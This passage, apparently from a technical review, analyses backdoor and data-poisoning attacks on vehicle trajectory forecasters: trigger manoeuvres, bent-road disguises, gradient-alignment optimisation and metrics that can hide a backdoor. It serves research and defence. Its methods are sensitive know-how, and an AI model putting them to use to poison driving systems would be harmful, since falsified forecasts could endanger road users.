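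Only the sample at 5 seconds trains the model to link the trigger to braking. The one at 3 seconds trains it to forecast braking without a trigger, which would raise its error on clean data. If the car supplies a sample every half second, 22 of its 25 samples contain some of the false braking, although the attacker intended only one. The car also visibly jumps 30 metres forward just after second 11, because the false path covers 30 metres in six seconds and the genuine one covers 60. The attacker could avoid the jump by leaving the car stopped until the end of the scene, but the traffic behind might then drive through it.

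Editing only the finished sample at 5 seconds would avoid the by-products, but that sample would then conflict with its neighbours. Argoverse is easier to poison in this respect because each five-second sequence is split into past and future only once.

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in forecasts of traffic flow and other measurements. The attacker writes the trigger and the false future into one continuous series, which the victim then cuts into windows. When optimising the trigger, the attacker counts a window as poisoned only if its input contains the entire trigger, and weights it by how much of the false pattern falls in its future. By this rule, the sample at 5 seconds in the table gets full weight and the others get none. A one-second trigger would fit completely into three half-second steps, so each edit would give the attacker more usable samples.

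Keeping the data consistent may weaken an attack. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacked models that learn how a simulated body's state changes after each action. The training data records each state twice, as the outcome of one step and as the starting point of the next. Their standard attack changes only the outcome, while a consistent version changes both copies. With a simulated walking humanoid, a clean model led to an average score of 868. The standard attack lowered it to 775 by altering 10% of the steps, and the consistent version lowered it to 784 by altering 5%. Hu and colleagues describe the consistent version as weaker, but the two attacks altered different shares of the steps, so these figures do not show how much consistency alone weakens the attack.

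### One vehicle can corrupt the forecast of another

In *BadNets*, the trigger is a sticker on the sign that the network misclassifies. A forecasting model processes all nearby vehicles together, so a trigger on one vehicle can cause an error in the forecast for another. Messaoud and colleagues found that even a car behind the target vehicle can trigger the false forecast, although drivers seldom have reason to react to what happens behind them.

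Triggering the backdoor from a second car lets the attacker keep a safe distance and makes the trigger harder to trace. An investigator who sees a wrong forecast for one car has no obvious reason to examine another car behind it.

In some attacks on forecasters, the trigger and the error involve the same vehicle. In the rewritten attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, the attacker drives the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle, and the model wrongly forecasts that vehicle's path. This is closer to an image backdoor in which a sticker on a sign makes the classifier mislabel that sign. It also leaves the attacker's car beside an ego vehicle that is about to react to a false forecast.

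In the attack on body motion, the trigger is in one arm and affects the forecast for that same person. Connecting the joints of one body helps a model forecast motion, because a swinging arm and a stepping leg move together.

The same connections could make an attack less precise. Lin and colleagues expect a trigger that works on one series to also work on closely related series, because forecasting models use the relations between them. In traffic, a trigger meant for one car might also disturb forecasts for nearby cars. This might suit the attacker, or it might make the poisoned model easier to notice.

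### Accidental activation

An attacker on a classifier has so many possible marks to choose from that they can pick one that almost never occurs by chance. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) found shapes like its traffic-cone trigger in only 129 of its clean camera images of roads, and textures like its mud trigger in none. The paper still calls false activations inevitable once a model is used in the open world.

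Ordinary driving varies much less than images do, so a backdoor's trigger can occur by chance. Messaoud and colleagues use a car about 25 metres ahead of the target vehicle as one trigger and a car about 25 metres behind it as another. Any driver who happens to keep that distance activates the backdoor, and clean training examples with a car in the same position weaken the attack.

Even an uncommon movement can occur too often for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Suppose a movement happens by chance near a vehicle once in 1,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 500 vehicles that each drive two hours a day, it would set off the backdoor about once a day. The company would then regularly have strange forecasts to investigate, all following the same movement.

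Movements that only resemble the trigger can also activate the backdoor. In simulations from *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, a driving policy learned to turn left suddenly when two cars passed it together. It also turned when only one car passed, unless the training data included such cases with the correct response.

These problems push attackers towards rare patterns, which may also be easier to poison. Lin and colleagues sorted moments in a traffic-flow dataset into ten groups by how badly a clean model forecast them, then tried the same simple attack on each group. The attack was more effective at moments that the clean model forecast poorly. The test used traffic volumes, so it only suggests that unusual vehicle movements would be similarly easy to poison.

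An attacker can make a trigger rare but still easy to drive by combining conditions. If 1% of situations include a car at a certain distance behind the target vehicle, 1% include a braking car, and the two are unrelated, then 0.01% include a car that brakes at that distance. Messaoud and colleagues call this a composite trigger and use it in their main experiments. But a rare pattern is also easier to find by searching the training data for unusual movements. Messaoud and colleagues found their own pattern of slowing, speeding up and slowing again by clustering the recordings.

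### Maps and physics

Traffic obeys rules that a program can check, whereas it is hard to specify which pixel values a photograph of a stop sign may contain. Cars usually stay on the road, do not pass through one another, and cannot exceed certain accelerations. Comparing trajectories with the map would catch a false right turn that leads into a building, but not a false braking manoeuvre in the correct lane. Messaoud and colleagues add that trajectory data are less complex than images and that the datasets are smaller, both of which should help a defender.

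People, however, find it much harder to spot changes in series of numbers than in pictures, as Lin and colleagues point out. Anyone can see that "speed limit" is the wrong label for a photograph of a stop sign. To check trajectories, an inspector would have to plot them first, and even then a false braking manoeuvre would look like any other. The extra structure in driving data therefore helps automatic checks more than it helps human inspectors.

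The attacker can also try to satisfy the checks. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues move the lanes in the poisoned sample until the false path stays on the road and points along the lane. They also shorten any path that would be too long to drive in the available time. A defender who has the original map could still compare it with the altered lanes, or notice that the same street has a different shape in other samples.

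### Measuring success

For an image classifier, the attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. A forecast almost never matches the attacker's path exactly, so researchers have to choose what to compare it with. If they want a success rate, they also have to choose how close to or far from that reference the forecast must be to count as a success.

The most direct measure is the error against the target response, which is the average distance between the forecast for a triggered input and the path the attacker chose. Messaoud and colleagues use ADE and FDE for this, with the attacker's path in place of the recorded one. Xu and colleagues call their version the backdoor-data error, the average distance in millimetres between the forecast joints and the attacker's movement. Their clean-data error is the same average for inputs without a trigger, measured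 against the genuine movement. In forecasts of Human3.6M one second ahead, the backdoor-data error was 168.5 mm for a clean model and 7.1 mm for a poisoned one. The clean-data error rose only from 118.3 to 121.1 mm.

The comparison with a clean model is essential, especially with best-of-k scoring. When Messaoud and colleagues counted only the best of five predicted paths, a clean model had an average error of just 3.3 m against the false braking path. One of five varied paths is likely to be slow even if the model is clean.

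Pourkeshavarz and colleagues instead adapt the two standard measures for classifiers, clean accuracy and attack success rate, by adding thresholds. They compare the errors of the poisoned and the clean model on each sample. Let $e_i$ be the poisoned model's error on sample $i$ and $c_i$ the clean model's, both measured against the recorded path, and let $e_i'$ and $c_i'$ be the errors on the same sample with the trigger added. With $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the measures over $n$ samples are

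$$\text{tCA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[e_i - c_i < 0.5\text{ m}\right], \qquad \text{tASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[e_i' - c_i' > 1\text{ m}\right]$$

The one-metre threshold is based on lane width. A car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has one metre free on each side, so a larger sideways deviation takes it out of the lane. The limit for clean data is stricter, at 0.5 m, so that tCA registers small changes that a victim might notice. The argument from lane width applies only to sideways errors. A forecast can also be a metre wrong along the lane, which at 10 metres per second means the car arrives a tenth of a second early or late. According to the supplement, raising the threshold to two metres lowers the success rate only from 95.3% to 89.2%, so most successes do not depend on the exact limit.

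The following example shows what tASR leaves out. A car drives straight and is 30 metres ahead after three seconds. The attacker wants the model to forecast a right turn that ends 21 metres ahead and 12 metres to the right. The table gives the final positions in metres, forward first and leftward second, and scores them by FDE.

| Forecast with the trigger present | Final position | Distance from recorded end | Counts towards tASR | Distance from attacker's end |
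|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | (29, 0) | 1 m | – | 14.4 m |
| Poisoned model A | (26, 0) | 4 m | Yes | 13 m |
| Poisoned model B | (25, −12) | 13 m | Yes | 4 m |

Model A forecasts that the car will go straight on, but a little more slowly. Its forecast ends 13 metres from where the attacker wanted, yet tASR counts it as a success because the error rose by three metres. Model B forecasts something close to the turn the attacker wanted, and tASR counts that equally as a success. The measure can also miss a real success. If the attacker wants a braking forecast and the recorded car happens to brake, the poisoned model's error may fall.

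Pourkeshavarz and colleagues require an effective attack to make the model behave as the attacker wants, but tASR does not measure this. It measures the damage the trigger causes, and it subtracts the clean model's error on the same triggered input so that inputs that confuse every model do not count. Reading tASR together with tCA also helps to separate the effect of the trigger from general harm to the model. In one of their tests on the forecaster TNT, tASR was 88%. The average error on clean data also rose, from 0.95 to 2.09 m, but this cannot explain all of the tASR. Because tCA was 73%, at most 27% of the clean samples can have worsened by more than a metre, and the trigger must account for most of the difference between 27% and 88%.

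*DTP-Attack* (2026), a run-time attack on forecasters, changed the forecast manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of cases and, in another kind of attack, multiplied the forecast error by 1.9 to 4.2. A changed manoeuvre matters more to a planner than a larger error does, but it demonstrates control only if the attacker chose that manoeuvre.

Only two of the measures used on backdoored forecasters can show that the attacker controls the forecast. These are the error against the target response and the backdoor-data error, and they show control only when they are far lower than for a clean model. Both are averages, so a low value does not show how often the attack fails. The nearest equivalent to a classifier's success rate would be the share of triggered forecasts that end within a fixed distance of the attacker's path, but none of these studies of vehicle or body motion reports it. tASR and the deviation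 from the recorded path show only that the forecast got worse. That may be enough for an attacker who just wants the ego vehicle to plan badly, but an attacker who wants it to swerve in a particular direction needs control over the forecast.

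## Dataset experiments with hand-designed driving manoeuvres

Messaoud and colleagues designed their triggers by hand, using a braking formula, fixed distances and a pattern they found in the data. They then trained a victim model, Autobot, on poisoned versions of nuScenes and tested how well it learned to link each trigger to a false forecast. *Latent Variable Sequential Set Transformers For Joint Multi-Agent Motion Prediction* (2021), which introduced Autobot, reports competitive results on nuScenes, so the victim was not a weak model.

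The experiments used two target responses, both chosen because most vehicles in nuScenes drive straight on. In the braking response, the target vehicle stays on its original path but slows down at a rate that depends on its starting speed. In the right-turn response, only the vehicle's sideways movement changes, so the false path veers right.

After training, they measured the clean error and the error against the false path. For the second measurement, they added the trigger to every evaluation sample, as Messaoud and colleagues explain in a 2024 conference version.

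### The braking trigger in numbers

The braking trigger that Messaoud and colleagues used is the even two-second stop described earlier. With $t'$ set to 2, its formula becomes $s(t) = v_0(t - t^2/4)$, where $v_0$ is the starting speed. At two positions per second, the forecaster would receive these distances in metres:

| Time | Braking from 5 m/s | Braking from 10 m/s | Constant 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
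| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 1 s | 3.8 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 s | 4.7 | 9.4 | 15 |
| 2 s | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The trigger car has stopped by the time the model makes its forecast, whatever its starting speed. Its earlier positions differ between samples because the formula uses the car's original speed and direction in the scene. The model therefore has to recognise a family of movements instead of one fixed sequence. According to the conference version, the researchers also added random noise to the triggers, since no driver would perform them exactly.

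### Comparing the trigger types

Messaoud and colleagues sort triggers into four types:

- **Spatial:** a vehicle is in a certain place, here about 25 metres ahead of the target vehicle or 25 metres behind it, measured along the lane.
- **Temporal:** a vehicle performs a certain movement at a random position around the target. They tested braking and a fixed pattern of slowing, speeding up and slowing again.
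- **Behavioural:** an added vehicle copies the movement of another vehicle in the scene.
- **Composite:** a vehicle performs a certain movement in a certain place.

The table compares the spatial, temporal and behavioural triggers, each paired with the braking response. Each cell shows ADE / FDE in metres for a single forecast path. Without poisoning, Autobot's clean error was 3.5 / 7.8.

| Trigger | Error against false path, 10% poisoned | Error against false path, 30% poisoned | Clean error after poisoning |
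|---|---|---|---|
| Car 25 m ahead | 5.6 / 12.9 | about 3.4 / 6 | 3.9 / 9 |
| Car 25 m behind | 5.9 / 13.7 | about 3.4 / 6 | 3.9 / 9 |
| Braking | over 6.4 / 15 | 4.1 / 8.8 | 5.2 / 11.9 (at 30%) |
| Slowing, speeding up, slowing | not stated | 2.9 / 4.9 | 3.8 / 8.7 (at 30%) |
| Two cars in synchrony | unclear | 2.4 / 8.2 | almost unchanged (at 10%) |

With the braking trigger, the poisoned model's forecasts were 6.4 m from the false braking path, only 2 m closer than an unpoisoned model's, which were therefore about 8.4 m away. The same calculation puts the unpoisoned model's forecasts about 21 m away at the last step.

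Against that standard, position alone had a moderate effect at 10% and a strong one at 30%. But it also raised the clean error, probably because many ordinary cars occupy the same positions.

Braking alone worked worst, removing only about a quarter of the 8.4 m at a 10% poisoning rate. At 30%, the attack worked better but raised the error on clean samples by almost half, which Messaoud and colleagues consider suspiciously high. Cars near the target often brake in ordinary traffic, so the poisoned model may have forecast braking in many clean samples too.

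The pattern of slowing, speeding up and slowing again was easier to learn. It is rarer than braking and has the same speeds in every sample, so the experiment cannot show which property helped. The fixed speeds also make the pattern less practical, because the attacker has to match them regardless of the surrounding traffic.

Two cars moving in synchrony gave the lowest average error. At 10%, the error changed by at most 5 cm on clean data and 2 cm on data with the trigger. At 30%, the average error against the false path improved "from 2.9m to 2.4m". These changes are hard to interpret because the paper does not make the starting point clear in either case. The final error of 8.2 m was worse than for the car 25 m ahead or behind.

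Besides needing a second driver, this trigger might activate by chance. Neighbouring cars often pull away from a traffic light almost together, and the paper does not report how closely two cars must match to set off the backdoor.

### Braking in a fixed position

The composite trigger combines braking with a fixed position, so one car can perform it. Messaoud and colleagues found that it worked about as well as two cars in synchrony, and they suggest this is because it combines position and movement. Neither part had been effective alone at 10%, but together they worked at 5%. At that level, with the braking response, the error against the false path was about the same as the model's error on clean data. The clean error rose by less than a metre, and the researchers argue that their attacks raise it less than *IMPOSITION* does.

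The paper is inconsistent about how practical this trigger is. It introduces the trigger as one that an attacker can execute with their own vehicle, but its conclusion about the attacks describes the trigger as hard to execute in practice. The earlier description fits the experiment better, because the attacker has to brake to a stop at roughly the right distance from the target vehicle, which is awkward in traffic but doesn't require a second driver.

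Making a single-car trigger rarer usually makes it easier to notice. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* describes a driving policy whose trigger was a car passing the ego vehicle, so any passing car set it off. According to the paper, a zigzag pass is an alternative, but such unnatural driving would be easier to notice. Braking at a set distance partly avoids this problem because each part of the trigger is ordinary.

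To check that the trigger changed the forecast, Messaoud and colleagues also measured the forecast's distance from the path the target vehicle actually took. For the braking response, with 5% of the data poisoned, the average distance rose from 3.5 m to 6.7 m and the final distance from 8.1 m to 16.4 m. For the right turn, the average distance rose from 3.5 m to 4.6 m and the final distance from 8 m to 11.7 m.

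The 6.7 m shift for braking is about as large as one would expect from a working backdoor. An unpoisoned model's forecasts are on average 3.5 m from the true path and 8.4 m from the false one, so the two paths must be between 4.9 m and 11.9 m apart on average. A model that reproduced the false path perfectly would show a shift in that range.

The shift may be smaller for the turn than for braking because the false turn is closer to the true path. In the braking response, the car falls further and further behind its true position, whereas in the turn it keeps up and only moves sideways. The smaller shift therefore does not prove that the model learned the turn less well.

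The paper does not state whether the starting value of 3.5 m came from an unpoisoned model that also had the trigger in its input. A car that suddenly stops beside or in front of another could change even an unpoisoned model's forecast, which might explain part of the shift. This seems less likely when the stopping car is behind the target, but only a test of an unpoisoned model with the trigger in its input could confirm that.

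### How precisely the attacker controls the forecast

Even when Messaoud and colleagues poisoned every training sample, the forecast was not exact. The error for braking stayed above two metres, and the error for the turn hardly fell below its level on clean data.

The response depends on the target vehicle's speed, which could be hard to judge if the recorded positions contain small errors. An error of 20 cm in one position changes the speed calculated over half a second by 0.4 m/s. If the car brakes evenly to a stop over six seconds, that speed error moves the stopping point by 1.2 m. A model can reduce the error by using several positions, but two seconds of nuScenes data contain only a few.

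At 5%, the forecasts missed the attacker's path by about 3.5 m on average and 8 m at the end. This may be accurate enough for an attacker who wants the ego vehicle to brake for a car that is not slowing down. The braking response stays on the target's original path, so much of the error probably lies along the lane, and the ego vehicle might still brake when the forecast stopping point is off by a car length or two.

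A turn requires more precision. Messaoud and colleagues assume lanes as narrow as 2.8 m and cars 1.77 m wide, which leaves about half a metre on either side. A backdoor with a final error of 8 m is too imprecise to reliably make the model forecast that a car will enter a particular lane, even if part of that error lies along the path.

The averages also don't show how often the attack works. An average error of 3.5 m could mean that almost every forecast misses by about that much, or that two thirds miss by only 1 m and the rest, at 8.4 m, are unaffected by the trigger. The second attack would be more precise when it worked but would fail one time in three. Messaoud and colleagues plotted one randomly selected scene for each response, from models with 30% poisoning. The forecasts clearly followed the response in both scenes, but two scenes are too few to establish a failure rate.

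### A trigger behind the target vehicle

In both of those scenes, the trigger vehicle was behind the target vehicle, and Messaoud and colleagues conclude that the trigger vehicle does not need any causal influence on the target. However, the car behind can help a forecaster predict the target's motion even without poisoning. Two cars approaching the same red light both brake, so braking by one is evidence that the other will brake, and the braking response could build on this correlation. The right turn is therefore stronger evidence that an attacker can create a link where none existed, since a car stopping behind another gives no reason to expect the one in front to turn right.

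Forecasters also depend on irrelevant vehicles even without an attack. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, had five people watch each scene in Waymo's validation data and mark every road user that influenced the self-driving car. They treated a road user as irrelevant only if none of the five had marked it. On average, 13% of road users counted as relevant. They then deleted all the others and used several models to forecast the self-driving car's path again.

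Deleting the irrelevant road users should not have changed the forecasts, but it changed the best-of-six error by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 m per scene, or 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. In most scenes the error changed very little, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 m. For one model, the deletion improved the forecast in 43% of scenes.

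Roelofs and colleagues suspect that models overfit to accidental patterns, such as the number of parked cars in a distant car park. A less worrying explanation they offer is that scenes with so few road users are rare in the training data, so the models handle them badly. In that case, deleting vehicles would change the forecast even if the model had not learned a false link to any particular vehicle.

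More recently, *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) measured the effect of individual vehicles using Shapley values, which show how much the forecast improves or worsens when one vehicle joins a group of others, averaged over the possible groups. On nuScenes, a few vehicles improved the forecast and many made it worse. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the model forecast little better with the surrounding vehicles than without them.

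Jost and colleagues also found that the influence of individual vehicles varied considerably between training runs of the same model. The same poisoned data might therefore produce a stronger backdoor in one run than in another. Messaoud and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, so differences of a few centimetres between triggers or poisoning rates may only reflect variation between runs. The gap between 8.4 m and 3.5 m is much too large to dismiss as such variation.

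Dataset size may also matter. When Roelofs and colleagues trained the same model on more of Waymo's data, it became less sensitive to irrelevant road users. nuScenes has only 32,186 training samples, so it might be easier than usual to teach a forecaster trained on it a false link to a car behind. Nobody has tested this by planting the same backdoor in datasets of different sizes.

### How best-of-k scoring hides a backdoor

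All of Messaoud and colleagues' errors in metres above are for a single forecast path. They repeated the composite attacks with five paths, counting only the closest one. With five paths, the unpoisoned model's average error against the false braking path was 3.3 m, compared with about 8.4 m for a single path. For the right turn, its error was 2.7 m.

This makes an attack harder to recognise from the scores. A drop from 8.4 m to 3.5 m is obvious, but there is much less room for improvement when the unpoisoned model starts at 3.3 m. Raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 30% lowered the error for braking by 0.4 m and left the error for the turn almost unchanged. The braking model's error on clean data also fell slightly, so a company comparing the two versions by that score would have preferred the one trained at the 30% rate.

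Researchers who forecast pedestrian movement have criticised the same kind of score for other reasons. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that a model can achieve deceptively low errors by producing many paths. *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2022) demonstrates this with a predictor that learns nothing. From a pedestrian's last speed and direction, it always outputs the same fan of 20 paths, in five directions and at four speeds. The slowest speed is a quarter of the pedestrian's current speed, so the fan always includes a path for someone who is about to stop.

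Training for this score may also change the forecasts. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) summarises an argument that a model trained this way learns the square root of the true probability distribution, which exaggerates rare outcomes. As a rough illustration, if cars in some situation drive on nine times as often as they brake, the model would give driving on only three times the weight of braking. Unexplained braking paths would then be common even in an unpoisoned model, so an engineer who saw one would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

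A backdoor could leave the score unchanged even with the trigger present. Suppose a model outputs five paths for a car and gives 70% probability to driving straight on and 10% to braking. The trigger swaps these two probabilities but does not move the paths. If the car drives straight on, the best-of-five error is the same as before, because the correct path is still among the five. But a planner that relies on the most probable path will now prepare for the car to brake.

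The miss rate would not reveal this either, because it counts a forecast as a miss only if none of the paths ends close to the true endpoint. Messaoud and colleagues propose it in their conference version as a formal measure of attack success but report no results with it. Negative log-likelihood, which Jost and colleagues use for most of their analysis, would reveal the swap because it takes the probabilities into account.

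This kind of hidden backdoor is still only a possibility. In the two scenes that Messaoud and colleagues plotted, the trigger altered the correct path. The braking response made the forecast paths shorter and more alike, and the right turn changed the direction of every path. A tester who knew the trigger could have seen the attack at once, but clean data alone would not have revealed it.

### A second model and dataset

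The earlier experiments tested one forecaster on one small dataset, which is a narrow basis for claims about forecasters in general. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models With Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed article in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, adds the forecaster Wayformer and the Argoverse 2 dataset. It keeps the same four types of trigger under slightly different names and adds a defence that filters out vehicles with unusually high attention weights. According to the abstract, altering 5% of the training samples was enough to redirect forecasts reliably. The abstract gives no errors in metres, so it does not show whether the attacker's control became more precise.

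Wayformer is a useful second test because its design differs from Autobot's. Both models use attention to combine information about different vehicles, however, so a backdoor that works on both gives little evidence about forecasters that do not use attention. Roelofs and colleagues also examined Wayformer and found that deleting irrelevant road users changed its error by an average of 25.7%.

Argoverse 2 models take five seconds of movement as input, so a two-second braking manoeuvre fills less than half of the input instead of all of it. The attacker could brake more gently over a longer time, which would be safer and would make the trigger usable at higher speeds. Stopping from 20 m/s takes a deceleration of 4 m/s² over five seconds, compared with 10 m/s² over two seconds.

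## Dataset experiments with optimised and disguised triggers

Messaoud and colleagues designed their triggers by hand and wrote the false path directly into the training data. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues instead used optimisation to design the poison, and tried to make the poisoned data look normal to an inspector. Their June 2023 paper, *IMPOSITION*, adds several vehicles to a scene. The rewritten paper, a preprint from November 2023 that appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, alters one vehicle's movement and bends the road.

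### A traffic scene as the trigger

In *IMPOSITION*, several vehicles activate the backdoor together. Each drives normally and only the combination is rare, so inspecting the vehicles one at a time would reveal nothing unusual, and normal traffic would seldom activate the backdoor by accident. However, the attacker has to get several drivers into position at the same moment. Messaoud and colleagues gave up on a two-car trigger for this reason.

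The optimised version of *IMPOSITION* keeps the genuine futures, so a defender who compared them with the original recordings would find no difference. Comparing the whole scenes would still reveal the added vehicles.

Its success rates of 78% to 89% count every forecast whose final error rose by more than a metre. This threshold is low for a forecast of several seconds, since misjudging a car's speed by 0.2 m/s produces an error of 1.2 m after six seconds. The figures therefore show that the scene disrupts the forecast, but not that the attacker can choose the predicted path.

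### Bending the road to hide a false future

The rewritten attack needs only one vehicle on the road. The attacker picks the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle and shifts its past positions slightly. An optimisation procedure searches for the shift that maximises a surrogate model's forecast error, measured either as overall distance or as deviation to one side. A penalty term keeps the movement within the limits of the kinematic bicycle model. The attacker then gives this vehicle a false future trajectory, such as a turn towards the ego vehicle.

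The model therefore mispredicts the path of the attacker's own car, which puts the attacker at some risk. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks* (2023) argues that attacks that rely on how another vehicle is driven may not appeal to attackers because they can be dangerous to carry out.

On the real map, the false future would cross a lane marking, and an inspector who plotted it might notice. The attacker therefore shifts every lane point beyond a chosen start sideways by a smoothly varying amount, until the false path stays on the road and points along its lane. The paths of other vehicles on the bent lanes shift with them. For example, if the attacker's car is to the left of the ego vehicle and its false future swings right, the attacker bends the road to the right, so an inspector sees two cars following a curve side by side.

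The bend exists only in the training data. When the ego vehicle is on the road, the map is correct and the attacker's driving is the only trigger.

A false path looks right on a bent road because a car there really would take it. But because the bend also explains the path, the model may learn only to follow lanes, which it should do anyway. To implant a backdoor, the attacker has to find bends that look harmless but still push the model towards the false forecast when the road is straight and the trigger is present.

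### Gradient alignment

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues write this search as a problem with two levels. Let $\delta(X)$ be the past that contains the trigger, $Y^{*}$ the false future, $\ell$ the real map and $\gamma(\ell)$ the bent one. $F$ is the forecaster, $\theta$ its parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ its error. Leaving out the averaging over poisoned scenes, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\gamma}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(\delta(X), \ell;\ \theta(\gamma)),\ Y^{*}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\gamma) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum \mathcal{L}\big(F(X, \gamma(\ell);\ \theta),\ Y\big)$$

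The right-hand part describes the victim's training, which produces parameters that depend on the bends in the data. The left-hand part describes the attacker's goal, which is to make the trained model output the false future when it receives the trigger and the real map. The attacker may choose only bends that make the false path look correct.

Solving this exactly would mean training a complete model for every bend the attacker wanted to try. Gradient alignment is a shortcut that needs far less training. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. The attacker calculates two gradients on the surrogate, $g_{\text{train}}$ for ordinary training on the bent scenes and $g_{\text{attack}}$ for training directly towards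 the false forecast, and adjusts the bends to minimise

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{attack}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{attack}} \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{A}$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. When $\mathcal{A}$ is close to 0, an ordinary training step on the poisoned scenes also moves the victim's model towards the backdoor.

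The gradients depend on the model's parameters, which change throughout training, so a bend that aligns the gradients at the start may do nothing later. The attacker therefore retrains the surrogate on the current poison several times during the search. The attacker also prefers to poison samples with large gradients, because they influence the parameters most. At a poisoning rate of 5%, choosing samples this way instead of at random raised the success rate by 5 to 19 percentage points, depending on the victim.

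The paper is inconsistent about what a poisoned sample contains. Its overview describes an altered past, a false future and a bent road. In the two-level formula, the victim trains on the vehicle's original past and future, and only the road is different. The algorithm combines the original past with a false future.

This affects whether a defender could find the trigger by searching the training data for unusual movements. The search might work if the data include the altered past. Otherwise it can't, because the trigger first appears when the attacker drives it. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues assume the second case when they discuss defences, writing that the triggers are not directly observable in the training data. This contradicts their own overview.

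It is also unclear how much of the bend the optimisation controls. The implementation section gives fixed values for the bend's curvature and sharpness, chosen by trial, so the optimisation might adjust only the starting point.

### Results on six forecasters

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues attacked two forecasters on nuScenes and four on Argoverse, always using a surrogate with a different architecture. They tried three surrogates for each Argoverse model, and the table shows the one with the highest success rate by average error, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Errors are ADE in metres. The last two columns use tCA, the share of clean samples whose error hardly changed, and tASR, the share of triggered samples whose error rose by more than a metre.

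| Victim | Surrogate | Unpoisoned model, clean data | Poisoned model, clean data | Poisoned model, trigger present | tCA | tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred (nuScenes) | PGP | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 89% | 77% |
| PGP (nuScenes) | LaPred | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 91% | 74% |
| HiVT (Argoverse) | MMTransformer | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95% | 91% |
| TNT (Argoverse) | MMTransformer | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 92% | 91% |
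| MMTransformer (Argoverse) | LaneGCN | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 82% | 80% |
| LaneGCN (Argoverse) | TNT | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 86% | 89% |

HiVT gives the clearest result. Poisoning raised its error on clean data by only 9 cm, but the trigger made the error almost five times as large. The paper does not state how many forecast paths count towards these errors, though the errors are low enough to suggest best-of-k scoring, which counts only the closest path. If so, even HiVT's closest path was on average 3.67 m from the recorded one when the trigger was present, so the trigger disturbed the whole set of forecasts.

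The attack was much easier to notice on MMTransformer, whose clean error more than doubled. With the other two surrogates, MMTransformer's clean error roughly doubled, to 1.39 m and 1.56 m. LaneGCN's rose by between 42% and 58%. Anyone who knew MMTransformer's usual score on Argoverse would see at once that something was wrong, although Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call the attack unnoticeable for all the models. A company training a new model on its own recordings might not notice, because it would have no earlier score to compare with.

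The table also lacks the unpoisoned model's error with the trigger present. The attacker designs the trigger by searching for movements that confuse a forecaster, as run-time attackers do, so HiVT might have made some of the 3.67 m error without any poisoning. The 91% success rate is better evidence of a backdoor because tASR subtracts the unpoisoned model's error on the same triggered input.

It is also unclear which vehicle was scored. Argoverse scores one selected vehicle per sequence, while the attack alters the one closest to the ego vehicle, and the paper does not explain what happens when these differ. If the clean errors came from the selected vehicle and the triggered errors from the closest one, part of the gap between them would be unrelated to the attack.

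As with *IMPOSITION*, none of these results shows whether the forecast came close to the false future.

The paper calls the trigger a specific pattern, but the algorithm calculates it from each scene's trajectories. If every scene needs its own shift, the attacker's driver cannot practise the movement beforehand. A computer in the attacker's car would have to calculate the shift while the car is in traffic, and the driver or an automatic controller would have to follow it closely.

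### Less knowledge and less data

All the victims in the table read the map as lists of points, as their surrogates do. Other forecasters read it as a top-down image, called a raster map. To test whether the attack transfers to these forecasters, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues designed poison with PGP and used it against Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, the two raster-map models that *IMPOSITION* had also attacked. They plot the results and describe both tCA and tASR as high at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. At higher rates, the attack succeeded more often but did more damage to ordinary forecasts.

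It makes sense that the poison carries over, because the attacker moves the road itself. The bend appears whether the victim's software draws the lanes as an image or stores them as coordinates. A disguise that depended on one way of encoding the map would be less likely to carry over.

The attack was stronger and harder to notice when the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. In the supplement, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 91.1% to 96.2% for HiVT and from 78.6% to 85.9% for MMTransformer, while tCA rose by 2.6 and 5.2 points respectively. Including the mixed results from *IMPOSITION*, a matching surrogate helped for three of four victims.

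When the surrogate differed from the victim's model, the choice of surrogate affected the attack's secrecy more than its success. TNT's clean error rose to 1.14 m with poison designed on MMTransformer and to 2.09 m with poison designed on HiVT, although the success rates were within three points of each other. An attacker who cannot see the victim's model cannot be sure which outcome to expect, but testing the poison on several other models first would give some indication.

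The attacker in these experiments could read the whole training set. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues repeated the attack with access to a random part of Argoverse:

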